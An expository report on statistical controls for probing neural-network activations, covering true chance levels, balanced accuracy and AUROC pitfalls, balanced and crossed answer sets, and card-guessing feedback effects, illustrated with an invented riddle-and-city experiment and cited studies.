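# Controls for Probing Experiments: Chance Levels, Balanced Answer Sets and Readings Taken Before the Input

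## What a probing experiment is and what its score is meant to show

A probing experiment tests what information a neural network holds partway through its computation. The experimenter runs the network on a set of inputs and records its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The experimenter then uses a second procedure to try to recover some property of each input from the activations alone, such as the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a film review, or the answer to a question. The score is usually the percentage of inputs for which the recovered property is correct. Researchers treat a score above chance as evidence that the activations contain information about the property.

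The method dates from the mid-2010s. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached small linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of a network and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed later work and formalised the set-up. A network *f* maps an input *x* to an output, and *f*ₗ(*x*) is its representation of *x* at layer *l*. A second function *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a guess about the property *z*. The probe's score depends on *g*, and on the data used to train and test *g*, as much as on *f*. A reader therefore can't tell whether a score of 87.8 per cent, Belinkov's example, is high or low without the comparisons that controls provide.

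### Layers, positions and the state

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that every layer uses and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe this vector, called the residual stream, as a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, the network can compute its prediction of the next token directly from it.

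In this report, a *state* is the vector that a network holds at one layer and one token position. The states for a prompt form a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer built around this grid for Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. A 20-token prompt produces 680 states in that model, not counting the row of input embeddings.

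Two components update a state as it rises through a layer. Writing *h*(*l*, *t*) for the state at layer *l* and position *t*, and leaving out normalisation, each layer computes

*h*(*l*, *t*) = *h*(*l*−1, *t*) + attention + MLP.

The attention term brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position separately.

A decoder-only transformer generates text from left to right, and its attention is *causal*, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Attention gives every pair of positions a compatibility score, then uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one. Before the softmax, a mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes its weight exactly zero. The *i*-th output therefore depends only on tokens 1 to *i*, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026)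 notes. The MLP does not mix positions, and each layer works only from the layer below, so the restriction holds through the whole stack. When a user edits one cell in the viewer that Zahedi and colleagues built and reruns the model, changes appear only above the edit and to its right.

None of this applies to networks with unmasked attention, where each token's context is the entire sequence, including later tokens (*Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, 2022).

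With causal attention, the state at the last token of a text can hold information about the whole text. An experimenter can use a state at a position before the text begins as a control, because it cannot hold any information about the text at any layer.

### Three kinds of reader

A *reader* is whatever turns a state into an answer. Three kinds are in common use, and they go wrong in different ways.

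The oldest is the trained linear probe. It multiplies the state by a matrix with one row per possible answer, adds a constant to each result and picks the answer with the highest total. The experimenter fits the matrix on states whose answers are known and scores it on states held back from the fitting. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained such probes on states at the last token before a model begins to write out its reasoning. On most tasks the probes predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is a coin toss.)

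A fixed lens needs no labelled examples. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate state by the network's output matrix, which converts states into scores for words. Gurnee and colleagues refined this with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they estimated how a small change to a state there changes the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens multiplies a state by that average, then applies the output matrix to rank the whole vocabulary. They gave a Claude model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found *spider* in the readout at intermediate layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Because the lens ranks single tokens, it has difficulty with names that span several, such as Buenos Aires.

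The third kind of reader is a language model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about states taken from another network. The oracle receives placeholder tokens followed by a question in ordinary text, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, the experimenter rescales the other network's state to the length of the oracle's state at the placeholders and adds it there. In one test, the networks under study had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

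### Twelve riddles and twelve cities

This section uses a small invented experiment as its running example. A network reads twelve short riddles, each of which points to one of twelve cities without naming it. For example, the answer to "Boats do the work of buses here, and at high tide the main square floods" is Venice. The experimenter takes the network's state at the last token of the riddle, from a middle layer, and the reader has to name the city from that state.

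A riddle together with its correct answer is an *item*, and the closed list of twelve cities is the *candidate set*. The *nominal chance* is one divided by the number of candidates, here 1/12 or 8.3 per cent. Any of the three readers can be used. A linear probe would have twelve rows, one per city, and would need training on the states of other riddles about the same cities. A lens would rank the twelve names by their place in its vocabulary list. A language model would receive the state and a prompt to name the city it concerns. Suppose the reader gets seven of the twelve riddles right, or 58 per cent.

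Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, ran a similar experiment on three small open models. Each input described one of 200 everyday objects without naming it and ended with "This object is called". He compared the model's state at "called" with its states when it reads the right name and ten control names, matched for familiarity to the model and length in tokens. The score was the reciprocal of the right name's rank among the eleven. The chance score is about 0.27, the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/11, rather than 0.09, which is the chance of ranking the right name first.

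The right name ranked above chance and above a baseline built from the bare word embeddings of the description. When the author inserted the same states into a second prompt and let the model put them into words, that reading stayed near chance. An experimenter with only this second reader would have had almost nothing to report. The positive result needs some caution because the paper is a single-author preprint, language models wrote the items, and the author's follow-up checks found the signal weak under some of his causal tests. Whether or not the positive result holds up, the disagreement between the readers is useful because it shows how much a score depends on the reader as well as the state.

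### From the score to the conclusion

The experimenter would like to say that the network has worked out the city that answers each riddle. A probe directly tests a narrower claim, which the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* sets out in presenting work by Hewitt and Liang. The claim is that the states have features that predict the property on examples held out from training, and do so better than some baseline representation, for a particular family of functions trained in a particular way on particular data. To conclude from this that the network has worked out the answer, the experimenter needs an argument with four premises.

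1. The score exceeds the stated chance level.
2. Nobody without the state could do as well.
3. The reader did not supply the answer through its own training.
4. The state holds more than a copy of the text.

Therefore the network has worked out the answer.

A probe's score does not show whether the network goes on to use the information the probe reads. Establishing that takes an intervention, such as changing the information and checking whether the network's answer changes. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the intermediate step is *Texas*. They could read the intermediate state or country both at the city's own token and at the final position. Swapping it for another at the city token could redirect the answer in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, but the model made no use of it at the final position.

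Seven correct out of twelve comfortably satisfies premise 1. A reader that picks cities at random gets seven or more right in about one of every 66,000 runs of twelve, so a significance test against the chance rate of 8.3 per cent rules out luck. With a lower success rate, the experimenter would need more readings to rule it out.

That test assumes the 8.3 per cent figure is right, but nothing in the set-up so far guarantees that each city is the answer exactly once. If four of the twelve riddles pointed to Paris, a reader that ignored the state and always answered "Paris" would score 33 per cent. Premise 2 therefore needs a comparison with the true *chance level*, the best expected score for a reader that is given everything except the state. The experimenter can calculate this level for the data at hand, or choose the riddles so that every city is correct equally often and favouring one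 city doesn't raise the score. Causal attention allows a further check. The same reader, with the same question and list, can take its reading from a position before the riddle starts, where its score cannot come from information in the riddle.

A reader can pass both of these checks and still have produced the answer itself. States usually preserve which words the text contained, so a flexible probe trained on enough labelled riddles could learn to answer "Venice" from *boats* and *tide*, even if the network had never connected those words with Venice. Premise 3 excludes this failure. For trained probes, the standard control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which no network can have learned in advance. The margin between the real score and the random-label score is the probe's *selectivity*. A fixed lens largely avoids this problem because it has not been trained on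 labelled riddles, but a language model does not, because it already has extensive knowledge of Venice. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes cases in which the describing model made up answers using knowledge that the network under study lacked. Random labels do not measure this, so the experimenter also has to ask the describing model the same question without giving it the state.

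Premise 4 deals with a state that merely preserves the input, as a photograph preserves a scene. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* points out that nobody credits a camera with learning to classify images because a classifier can learn to label its pictures. Likewise, if a state preserved the riddle word for word, a capable reader could reconstruct the riddle and solve it, a route known as *text inversion*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, report that recent studies found this and similar shortcuts to be severe and widespread among language-model readers. The control is to give the reader the text instead of the state. If the reader cannot solve the riddle from the text but can name the city from the state, then the network solved it. If the reader does equally well from the text, the score does not show which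 of them solved it. The premise must also be read more strictly than it is worded. The "more" in the state must be the city itself, in a form that the reader can pick up without solving anything, so a state that held the riddle plus a note of its grammar would not be enough.

Without premise 4, the argument still supports the claim that the state carries information about the answer, but this claim is much weaker than it sounds. Belinkov notes that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between property and state, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Because a state is a function of the input text, it can't carry more information about the city than the riddle does, and a perfect copy of the riddle carries exactly as much. By that measure, a network that solved every riddle would score no higher than one that only stored them.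 Solving a riddle changes how easily a simple probe can extract the city, while the amount of information stays the same or falls.

The weaker conclusion is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues count audits for sensitive information among the proper uses of probing. An auditor checking whether a stored state would reveal a patient's diagnosis does not need to know whether the network inferred the diagnosis or copied it from the notes.

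## Chance as the best score without the state

The experimenter needs to know the true chance level to test premise 2, that nobody without the state could do as well as the reader did. Nominal chance is the right figure only under conditions that many datasets don't meet.

### The formula and its special cases

Let *v* be everything the reader receives except the state. For the riddles, *v* might be the question and the list of cities in the order shown. A state-blind reader is a rule that turns each *v* into an answer. Suppose the answer is Paris for half of the items with a particular *v*, Rome for a third and Venice for the rest. The best rule always answers "Paris" for this *v* and is right half the time. Sometimes answering "Rome" instead would lower its expected accuracy, because "Rome" is right only a third of the time.

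The same reasoning holds for every *v*, so the best expected accuracy is an average of these largest shares:

chance level = Σᵥ P(*v*) · maxₐ P(*a* | *v*)

Here P(*v*) is the proportion of items with that *v*, and P(*a* | *v*) is the proportion of those items whose correct answer is *a*.

Two baselines follow from the formula. If every item has the same *v*, the sum has one term, the overall frequency of the most common answer. If all *K* candidates are also equally frequent, that frequency is 1/*K*, the nominal chance. The chance level is never below the most-common-answer baseline, because a reader can always ignore *v* and give the most common answer. That baseline is never below nominal chance, because the most common of *K* answers must account for at least 1/*K* of the items.

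Nominal chance is the exact expected score of a reader that picks a candidate at random, however uneven the answers are. Few real readers pick this way. A trained probe learns the answer frequencies from its training labels, and a language model may choose Paris more often because the name was common in its training data.

Suppose there are forty riddles about ten cities, and the answer to twelve of them is Paris. Nominal chance is 10 per cent, but a reader that always answers "Paris" scores 12/40, or 30 per cent. A probe that gets fourteen right, or 35 per cent, scores three and a half times nominal chance but only two riddles more than the constant answer. Suppose also that the question has two wordings, each used for twenty riddles. The answer is Paris for twelve of the riddles that ask "Which capital is this?" and Venice for seven of those that ask "Which port is this?" A reader that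 uses only the wording can then score 19/40, or 47.5 per cent, so the probe's 35 per cent is well below chance.

Luck aside, a score above the chance level cannot come from *v* alone. A score below it does not show that the reader ignored the state, because the reader may have used the state but made poor use of *v*. For the same reason, the margin over a baseline does not measure the state's contribution. If the probe got six of the Paris riddles and eight of the others, it gained eight items that the constant guess missed and lost six that the constant guess got right. The five-point margin reflects only the net gain of two items. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, reports losses alongside gains for this reason.

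### Regularities that lift the level

Unequal answer frequencies are the simplest cause, and the easiest to find by counting. Answers can also depend on position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a method has to name the step at which an agent's run failed. In the τ-bench benchmark, replaying the run could verify a decisive step for only 11.1 per cent of failures. For most of the rest, the official answer is the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step is almost always right. On one set of 34 failures in an airline task, a method could score 0.88 using position alone. When the analysis kept only failures with a verified step, the correct answers were in the middle of the run and position gave almost no advantage.

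Wording can also provide cues to the answer. The probes in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) assigned descriptions to one of ten emotions, so nominal chance was 10 per cent. The best probe reached 63.6 per cent, but a classifier that saw only which words each description contained reached 54.6 per cent. The probe therefore beat the word-only classifier by 9 points, compared with 54 points over nominal chance. Training the probe on shuffled labels gave 10.6 per cent. This control could not have revealed the word cues, because shuffling breaks the link between words and emotions along with every other link.

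Whether the wording of an item belongs in *v* depends on the reader and on the claim. A language model that receives the text along with the state has direct access to the wording. A linear probe receives only the state, so anything it uses from the wording must come through the state. Strictly, the probe's chance level is the most-common-answer baseline. Beating that baseline shows that the state carries information, though this may be only that the text contained a certain word. To claim that the network worked something out, an experimenter has to include the text in *v*. But a perfect solver could name every city from the riddles alone, which would put the chance level at 100 per cent. It is therefore more useful to compare the probe with simple readers of the text, such as those that use only word counts.

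In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reports a probe that beat a constant guess by a wide margin but beat classifiers without access to the model's state by only a few points. He put 784 factual questions to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trained the probe on the state just before the answer to tell whether a question concerned events after the model's training cutoff. Since 488 of the questions did, a constant guess scores 62 per cent. The probe scored 98.2 per cent, 36 points higher. Classifiers given only features of the question's text scored 94.0 to 95.2 per cent, because nearly every post-cutoff question names a year. Kazei treats the probe's 3-point lead over the best of these classifiers as a check that the questions worked as intended, not as evidence about the model's internals.

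Finally, *v* can rule out candidates. If the question asks for an Italian city and the list contains only two, the chance level for that item is at least 50 per cent, however long the list is. The candidates themselves can also reveal the answer, for example when only one is grammatical or only one is plausible.

### Nominal and real chance in three studies

The largest gap between nominal and measured chance comes from brain recordings, where the "state" is electrical activity recorded from the scalp (EEG). Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, recorded one person reading Sherlock Holmes stories word by word for about 49 hours. Their decoder ranked the words in a pool of 512 trials and scored a hit when the right word was in its top ten. The pools held 299 distinct words on average, so nominal chance was 10/299, or 3.34 per cent. However,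 a common word fills many of the 512 places, so it accumulates probability whatever the EEG looks like. To measure this effect, Marquardt and colleagues shuffled the decoder's predictions among the trials and scored them again. The shuffled predictions hit 14.31 per cent of the time and the real ones 25.96 per cent. The decoder therefore scored almost eight times nominal chance but only 1.8 times measured chance.

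Even 14.31 per cent may be below the chance level as the formula defines it. The shuffle measures how well this decoder's predictions score when paired with the wrong recordings. The best reader without any EEG would put the ten most frequent words first on every trial. In ordinary English prose, the ten most common words make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the text, so such a reader might come close to the decoder's score. The shuffled comparison still supports the claim that the EEG carried information, because the decoder did better with the right recording than with the wrong one, but it doesn't show that reaching 26 per cent requires the recording.

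Marquardt and colleagues also narrowed the pools to consecutive words from a single recording, so that recognising which passage the person was reading no longer helped. Measured chance rose to 18.30 per cent and the margin fell from 11.6 to 6.7 points. In the version with a transformer and context-dependent targets, the margin was 7.8 points. When they masked all the EEG and left only each word's position in the recording, 2.7 of those points remained. All these figures come from one participant and from the same data used to select the models, so Marquardt and colleagues describe the scores as upper bounds.

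When a signal is weak, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a small transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly on questions about an artificial world of entities and relations. Each question follows a chain of relations to one of forty possible answers. Using questions the model could not yet answer correctly, he probed the states just before the answer to see whether the future answer was already present. For questions in English-like sentences, the probe was right 5.62 per cent of the time.

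| What the probe is compared with | Score | Probe's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on an untrained network | 2.48% | 3.14 points |
| Uniform guess among forty answers | 2.50% | 3.12 points |
| Same probe with permuted labels, average | 2.85% | 2.77 points |
| Answer frequencies among the same questions | 4.83% | 0.79 points |

The probe gets about 56 questions right in every thousand, while a reader who knew the answer frequencies but not the network's state would get 48. Compared with a uniform guess instead, the probe more than doubles chance, which suggests that the network holds a good deal of information about answers it can't yet give. The permutation test gave *p* = 0.013, so the association between states and answers is probably real, though the strength of this evidence depends on the number of readings and on what the permutation holds fixed. Lam-Muir calls the effect weak,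 and the probe made correct predictions for only sixteen of the forty answers.

The two controls that reuse the probe, an untrained network and permuted labels, both scored near the uniform figure and well below the frequency baseline. The probe did not reach the best available guess in either control, so neither would have shown how high a score is possible without the state. The result was more robust in a second version of the task, which used opaque symbols instead of sentences. There the probe reached 10.2 per cent against a frequency baseline of 4.6 per cent, and the conclusion is much the same whichever baseline is used.

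The third study uses no states and measures only the value of *v*. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, assembled 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Nominal chance is 0.250. Always answering A scores 0.289, because the correct option is in first place slightly more often than elsewhere. Always choosing the option with the most words scores 0.301. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.383 over eight random orders of the options when given the options without the question.

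One question in the examination is about what a child under fourteen may do independently. Two of the options are "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first phrase appears in the civil code, so a reader who knows the code can favor it without seeing the question. Counting letters or comparing lengths would not reveal this cue. An experimenter who gave a language model options like these along with a state could easily mistake the model's knowledge of the law for information in the state.

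Ovcharov's data can also be used to calculate the score a model should get just from favouring certain answer positions. On the 8,128 questions left after he removed those Haiku could often guess, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.292 without seeing the question, and it answered A 92 per cent of the time. If *q*ⱼ is how often a model picks position *j* and *r*ⱼ is how often the correct option is there, the score expected from this habit alone is the sum of *q*ⱼ*r*ⱼ over the four positions. For Llama this is 0.287, so the habit accounts for all but 0.005 of a score that could be mistaken for a sign of a small leak.

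### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

Researchers often deal with unequal answer frequencies by changing the metric, for example to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rates for each answer. In the example with forty riddles, a reader that always says "Paris" gets all the Paris riddles right and all the riddles for the other nine cities wrong, so its balanced accuracy is one tenth. More generally, any reader that guesses without looking at *v* scores exactly 1/*K*. Using balanced accuracy is equivalent to reweighting the items so that every answer is equally common.

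AUROC, called AUC in the previous section, suits questions with two possible answers. Ties between a positive and a negative case count as half, so a reader that gives every case the same score gets 0.5, whether positives make up half of the cases or one in a hundred. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which probes states for signs of faulty tool calls, uses AUROC because error rates vary between models.

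Both metrics restore the nominal value for a reader that learns nothing from *v*, but they do not correct for a link between *v* and the answer. Suppose fifty questions have the answer "yes" and fifty "no". Forty of the "yes" questions and ten of the "no" questions use one template, and the rest use another. A reader that looks only at the template has an accuracy of 80 per cent. Its balanced accuracy is also 80 per cent and its AUROC is 0.80, because the two answers were already equally frequent.

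*Why2Speak* (2026) faced this problem when probing a model that decides when to intervene in a conversation. The study used AUROC as its main metric because the model usually stays silent. But the examples of intervention came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the silent examples came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. When the researchers compared examples within a single family of scenarios, the score for readings taken before the model began to reason fell close to that of a text-only baseline, while the score for readings taken after the reasoning stayed near its maximum.

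Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the reason in a formula. He studied probes that predict early in a model's reasoning whether its solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. AUROC compares pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, and each pair comes either from the same problem or from two different ones. If λ is the fraction of pairs from the same problem, then

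pooled AUROC = λ · AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) · AUROC between problems

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. Its AUROC between problems can be very high, because attempts at easy problems succeed more often. When a dataset has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC compares only attempts at different problems. A high AUROC then can't show that the state contains any information about the attempt beyond which problem it belongs to.

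The effect is large in practice. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut scored each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without looking at the attempt itself. This score reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that reads the first four tokens of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496, about chance, within problems. A follow-up probe designed for comparisons within problems detected a small signal, mostly in three problems, so the near-chance result doesn't rule out information that distinguishes attempts at the same problem.

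An AUC of 0.5 is no more dependable as a chance level than an accuracy of 1/*K*. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) predicts facts about people from their eye movements. With shuffled labels, the average AUC was 0.49 to 0.51 on most tasks. On one task, however, labels were shuffled only among people who had read the same program, which preserved the link between program and label. One measure of eye movements still averaged 0.71 after this shuffling, so a score of 0.71 with the real labels would have been no better than chance.

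### Why a baseline gives only a lower bound

The formula assumes that the experimenter knows P(*a* | *v*). For answer frequencies and list positions, the experimenter can estimate it by counting. Wording is harder because almost every text is unique, so each text would have a single answer and counting would give a chance level of 100 per cent. A classifier trained on some texts and tested on others avoids this problem, but it finds only the patterns it can learn. One can therefore object that nobody can measure the best score without the state, and that defining chance this way has no practical use.

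The objection is right about measurement, but an incomplete estimate is still useful. Sampling error aside, the score of any state-blind reader the experimenter builds is a lower bound on the chance level, because the best possible one does at least as well. If a state-blind reader matches the probe, the probe's score cannot support premise 2, whether or not better readers exist. If the probe scores higher, the experimenter has ruled out only the cues that this baseline could use, so the baseline should be as strong as possible. Kazei fitted four baselines to each of his tasks and counted only the probe's margin over the best of them. He also warns that margins of a point or two can arise from selection, because he takes the probe's best result from 29 layers but the best baseline result from only four baselines.

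Ovcharov's next step shows how loose the bound can be. He discarded every item that Haiku answered correctly in at least five of eight attempts without seeing the question. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku scored 0.204, below nominal chance, and an experimenter with no other baseline would have called the set clean. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 0.515 on the same items, also without seeing the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.320. Most of the other models scored close to what their tendency to pick certain answer positions would produce, so testing several weak baselines would not have revealed the problem either.

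Researchers who build language datasets have long used *partial-input baselines*, models trained and tested on only part of each input. In SNLI, a well-known dataset, each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should have to guess, so if it beats chance, the dataset contains a shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) accept this inference in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, but they reject the converse, that a baseline at chance shows the dataset has no shortcut.

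They built two versions of SNLI to show why. In one, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model given only the hypothesis gets three identical inputs with different labels, so its accuracy can't exceed one third, even though the label is in the premise. A model given only the premise would expose this pattern by predicting every label correctly, so the other version splits the clue into two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, but each pair occurs with only one. The largest P(*a* | *v*) is therefore one third when *v* is either half of the input, and 1 when *v* is both.

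A riddle experiment could contain a similar pattern by accident. Suppose the right city is in the upper half of the list whenever the question begins with "Which" and in the lower half whenever it begins with "What". If both openings are equally common, checking either the list positions or the wording alone won't reveal the pattern. But a reader that combines them can rule out six of the twelve cities and double its chance of a correct guess.

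Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real dataset. Their model was right 70.1 per cent of the time when given only the hypothesis. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised its accuracy to 74.6 per cent and corrected 15 per cent of its earlier errors. The added nouns look useless to a human reader. In one item, adding "camera" to "The young boy is crying" changes the model's answer to the correct one, contradiction, apparently because similar training items pair cameras with smiling children.

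*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding such weaknesses, points out that a baseline's high score from partial input doesn't identify the cue responsible. *Auditing Failure Attribution* notes that it also doesn't show that another model relies on that cue. A probe and a word-count classifier may both score 55 per cent in different ways. To test whether a reader follows a cue, the experimenter can change the cue without changing the correct answer and see whether the reader's answer changes.

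An experimenter who controls the data can avoid much of the estimation. If the design makes all *K* candidates equally likely for every *v*, each maximum in the formula is 1/*K*, and no state-blind reader can beat nominal chance. Ovcharov achieved this for list position by putting the correct option in each of the four places in turn. A model that ignores the content of the options must then average exactly 0.250, because its accuracies in the four places add up to one. Sonnet had a very strong position habit, answering correctly 12 per cent of the time when the correct option came first and 65 per cent when it came last. Its four accuracies still added up to 1.43, and the excess over one must come from the content of the options. Removing that kind of cue requires control over the candidates themselves, which a balanced answer set provides.

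## Answer sets in which each candidate is correct once

To build a balanced answer set, the experimenter gives the reader the same list of *N* candidates with every item and writes *N* items so that each candidate is the correct answer to exactly one. For the riddles, this means twelve cities and twelve riddles, one per city, with all twelve names listed each time. To get more readings, the experimenter can write *mN* items and make each candidate correct *m* times.

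### Fixed guesses and fixed rankings

A reader that gives the same answer to every item scores exactly 1/*N*, whichever candidate it picks, because each candidate is correct for exactly one of the *N* items. With twelve riddles, for example, a reader that always answers "Paris" gets the Paris riddle right and the other eleven wrong.

A reader may also favour some candidates without always choosing the same one. Suppose it picks candidate *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, whatever the item. It then has probability *q*ⱼ of being right on the item whose answer is *j*. Since each candidate is the answer once, its expected number of hits is *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*_N = 1, and its expected score is again 1/*N*, whatever its preferences. A language model that always answered Paris would score 30 per cent on the set of forty riddles where Paris was the answer to twelve, but would score no better than chance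 on a balanced set.

Lenses and many probes produce a ranking instead of a single answer. If a reader ranks the candidates in the same order every time, the correct answer is in first place for one item, in second place for another, and so on down to place *N*. Three results follow:

- The correct answer is among the first *k* for exactly *k* items, so top-*k* accuracy is *k*/*N*.
- The mean rank of the correct answer is (1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2.
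- The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*)/*N*.

With twelve cities, each correct once, a fixed ranking has a top-3 accuracy of 25 per cent, a mean rank of 6.5 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.26. These figures depend on the answer set being balanced. In the unbalanced EEG pools that Marquardt and colleagues used, a fixed top ten of common words could do far better than nominal chance.

### Visible material that varies between items

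When the question, the list and the order of the list are the same every time, a state-blind reader cannot tell one item from another. It can only make a fixed guess or guess at random, so a balanced answer set is enough to keep its expected score at 1/*N*. When the visible material *v* varies, a state-blind reader can vary its answers too, so the experimenter also needs to pair the answers with the visible material at random.

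Suppose *N* items have visible material *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, and the experimenter assigns the *N* answers to them by a random permutation, with all permutations equally likely. A state-blind rule produces an answer *g*ᵢ for each item *i*. The rule may use all the visible material, but none of that material depends on the permutation, so the probability that *g*ᵢ is correct is 1/*N*. Adding these probabilities over the *N* items gives one expected hit, or an expected score of 1/*N*. The hits on different items are not independent, but the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even for dependent variables.

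In the riddle experiment, the experimenter cannot pair cities with riddles at random, because each riddle determines its city. The experimenter can still randomise whatever else the reader receives, such as the wording of the question, the order of the list and the riddle's place in the sequence.

If question wordings are not paired with answers at random, a balanced answer set only prevents a reader from beating chance by giving the same answer every time. Suppose the experimenter writes four riddles about capitals, four about ports and four about other cities, and asks "Which capital is this?", "Which port is this?" and "Which city is this?" respectively. Each city is still correct once, but a reader that always answers "Paris" to the first question, "Venice" to the second and "Milan" to the third gets three of the twelve riddles right, or 25 per cent.

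If a set of *N* items contains *M* distinct versions of *v*, the chance level is *M*/*N*. The *n* items that share a version all have different answers, so the most common answer has a share of 1/*n*. These items make up *n*/*N* of the set, so each version contributes (*n*/*N*) · (1/*n*) = 1/*N* to the chance level. If every prompt includes the number of its riddle, *M* equals *N* and the chance level is 100 per cent. A reader could easily reach 100 per cent if the experimenter had written the riddles in the order of the list, because "Riddle 4 of 12" would then mean the fourth city.

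The proof is consistent with the formula, even though the formula still gives 100 per cent when the numbers are assigned at random. The proof covers rules fixed without knowledge of the draw, whereas the formula gives the score of the best rule for the pairing that was actually drawn, and that rule may be just a table of the right answers. Random pairing therefore protects against any reader that has had no access to the answers, but a reader that has seen them, in training or through feedback, may have learned part of the table.

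A deck of distinct cards is a balanced answer set because each card appears once. *Guessing Strategies for Shuffling Machines* (2025) uses a position matrix, which lists the probability of finding each card at each position, to calculate how many cards a player can expect to guess correctly. A player who learns nothing during the game does best by guessing the most likely card at each position, and the expected number of correct guesses is the sum of those cards' probabilities. After a perfect shuffle of *n* cards, every probability is 1/*n* and the sum is one. After a poor shuffle, some cards are more likely in some positions, so the sum exceeds one even though each card still appears once.

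### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, each version of the visible material appears with every answer equally often. With *M* versions and *N* answers, using each pairing once takes *MN* readings. A rule that uses only the visible material gives one answer per version, which is correct for one of that version's *N* readings. The rule is therefore correct on exactly *M* of the *MN* readings, or 1/*N*. Unlike the result for random pairing, this count is exact, and it holds even for a rule fitted to the answers afterwards.

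The experimenter crosses the three wordings with the twelve cities by asking all three questions about every riddle, which takes 36 readings. Each wording must fit every city, so "Which capital is this?" cannot be used. The rule that assigns one city to each wording is now correct on three of the 36 readings.

If the list order never changes, always choosing the last option scores 1/12. But this habit can still hide information, because the reader may miss cities near the top for reasons unrelated to the state. Rotating the list through twelve orders for each riddle removes this problem but requires 144 readings. Another plan needs only twelve readings and gives each riddle its own shuffled order, chosen so that the correct city occupies each position once. Always choosing the same position still scores 1/12, but each order occurs with only one answer, so a reader trained on such data could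 learn to recognise the answer from the order.

The experimenter also has to cross combinations of features, not just individual features, or a pattern like the paired code words of Feng and colleagues can remain. Crossing three wordings and twelve list orders with twelve cities takes 432 readings. If that is too many, the experimenter can cross the features most likely to matter and assign the rest at random.

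Crossing can also be applied to the text of an item, if a small change to the text changes the answer. One example is the riddle "The elder sister lives where boats do the work of buses, the younger where a red bridge crosses a foggy strait. Name the elder sister's city." Swapping *elder* and *younger* in the first sentence changes the answer from Venice to San Francisco but keeps the word counts the same. A classifier that uses only word counts must give both versions the same answer, so it can be right about at most one of them.

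### Elimination and card guessing

Because each candidate is correct only once, every answer a reader learns narrows down the rest. Diaconis and Graham (1981), in *The Analysis of Sequential Experiments with Feedback to Subjects*, calculated how much this helps a guesser. Their work was motivated by taste tests, medical trials and experiments on extrasensory perception (ESP) in which a subject guesses the cards of a shuffled deck one at a time.

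For *n* distinct cards and no feedback, every strategy has one expected hit. If the subject sees each card after guessing it, the best strategy is to name any card that has not yet appeared. With *i* cards left, the guess is right with probability 1/*i*, so the expected number of hits is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

For twelve cities this is 3.10 hits, or 26 per cent instead of 8.3. If the subject learns only whether each guess was right, the best strategy is to name one card until it appears, then another, and so on. The expected number of hits is then 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + … + 1/*n*!, or about 1.72.

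Feedback can also lower a score. If, after the first guess, a subject names only cards that have already been drawn, only the first guess can be right, so the expected total is 1/*n* hits.

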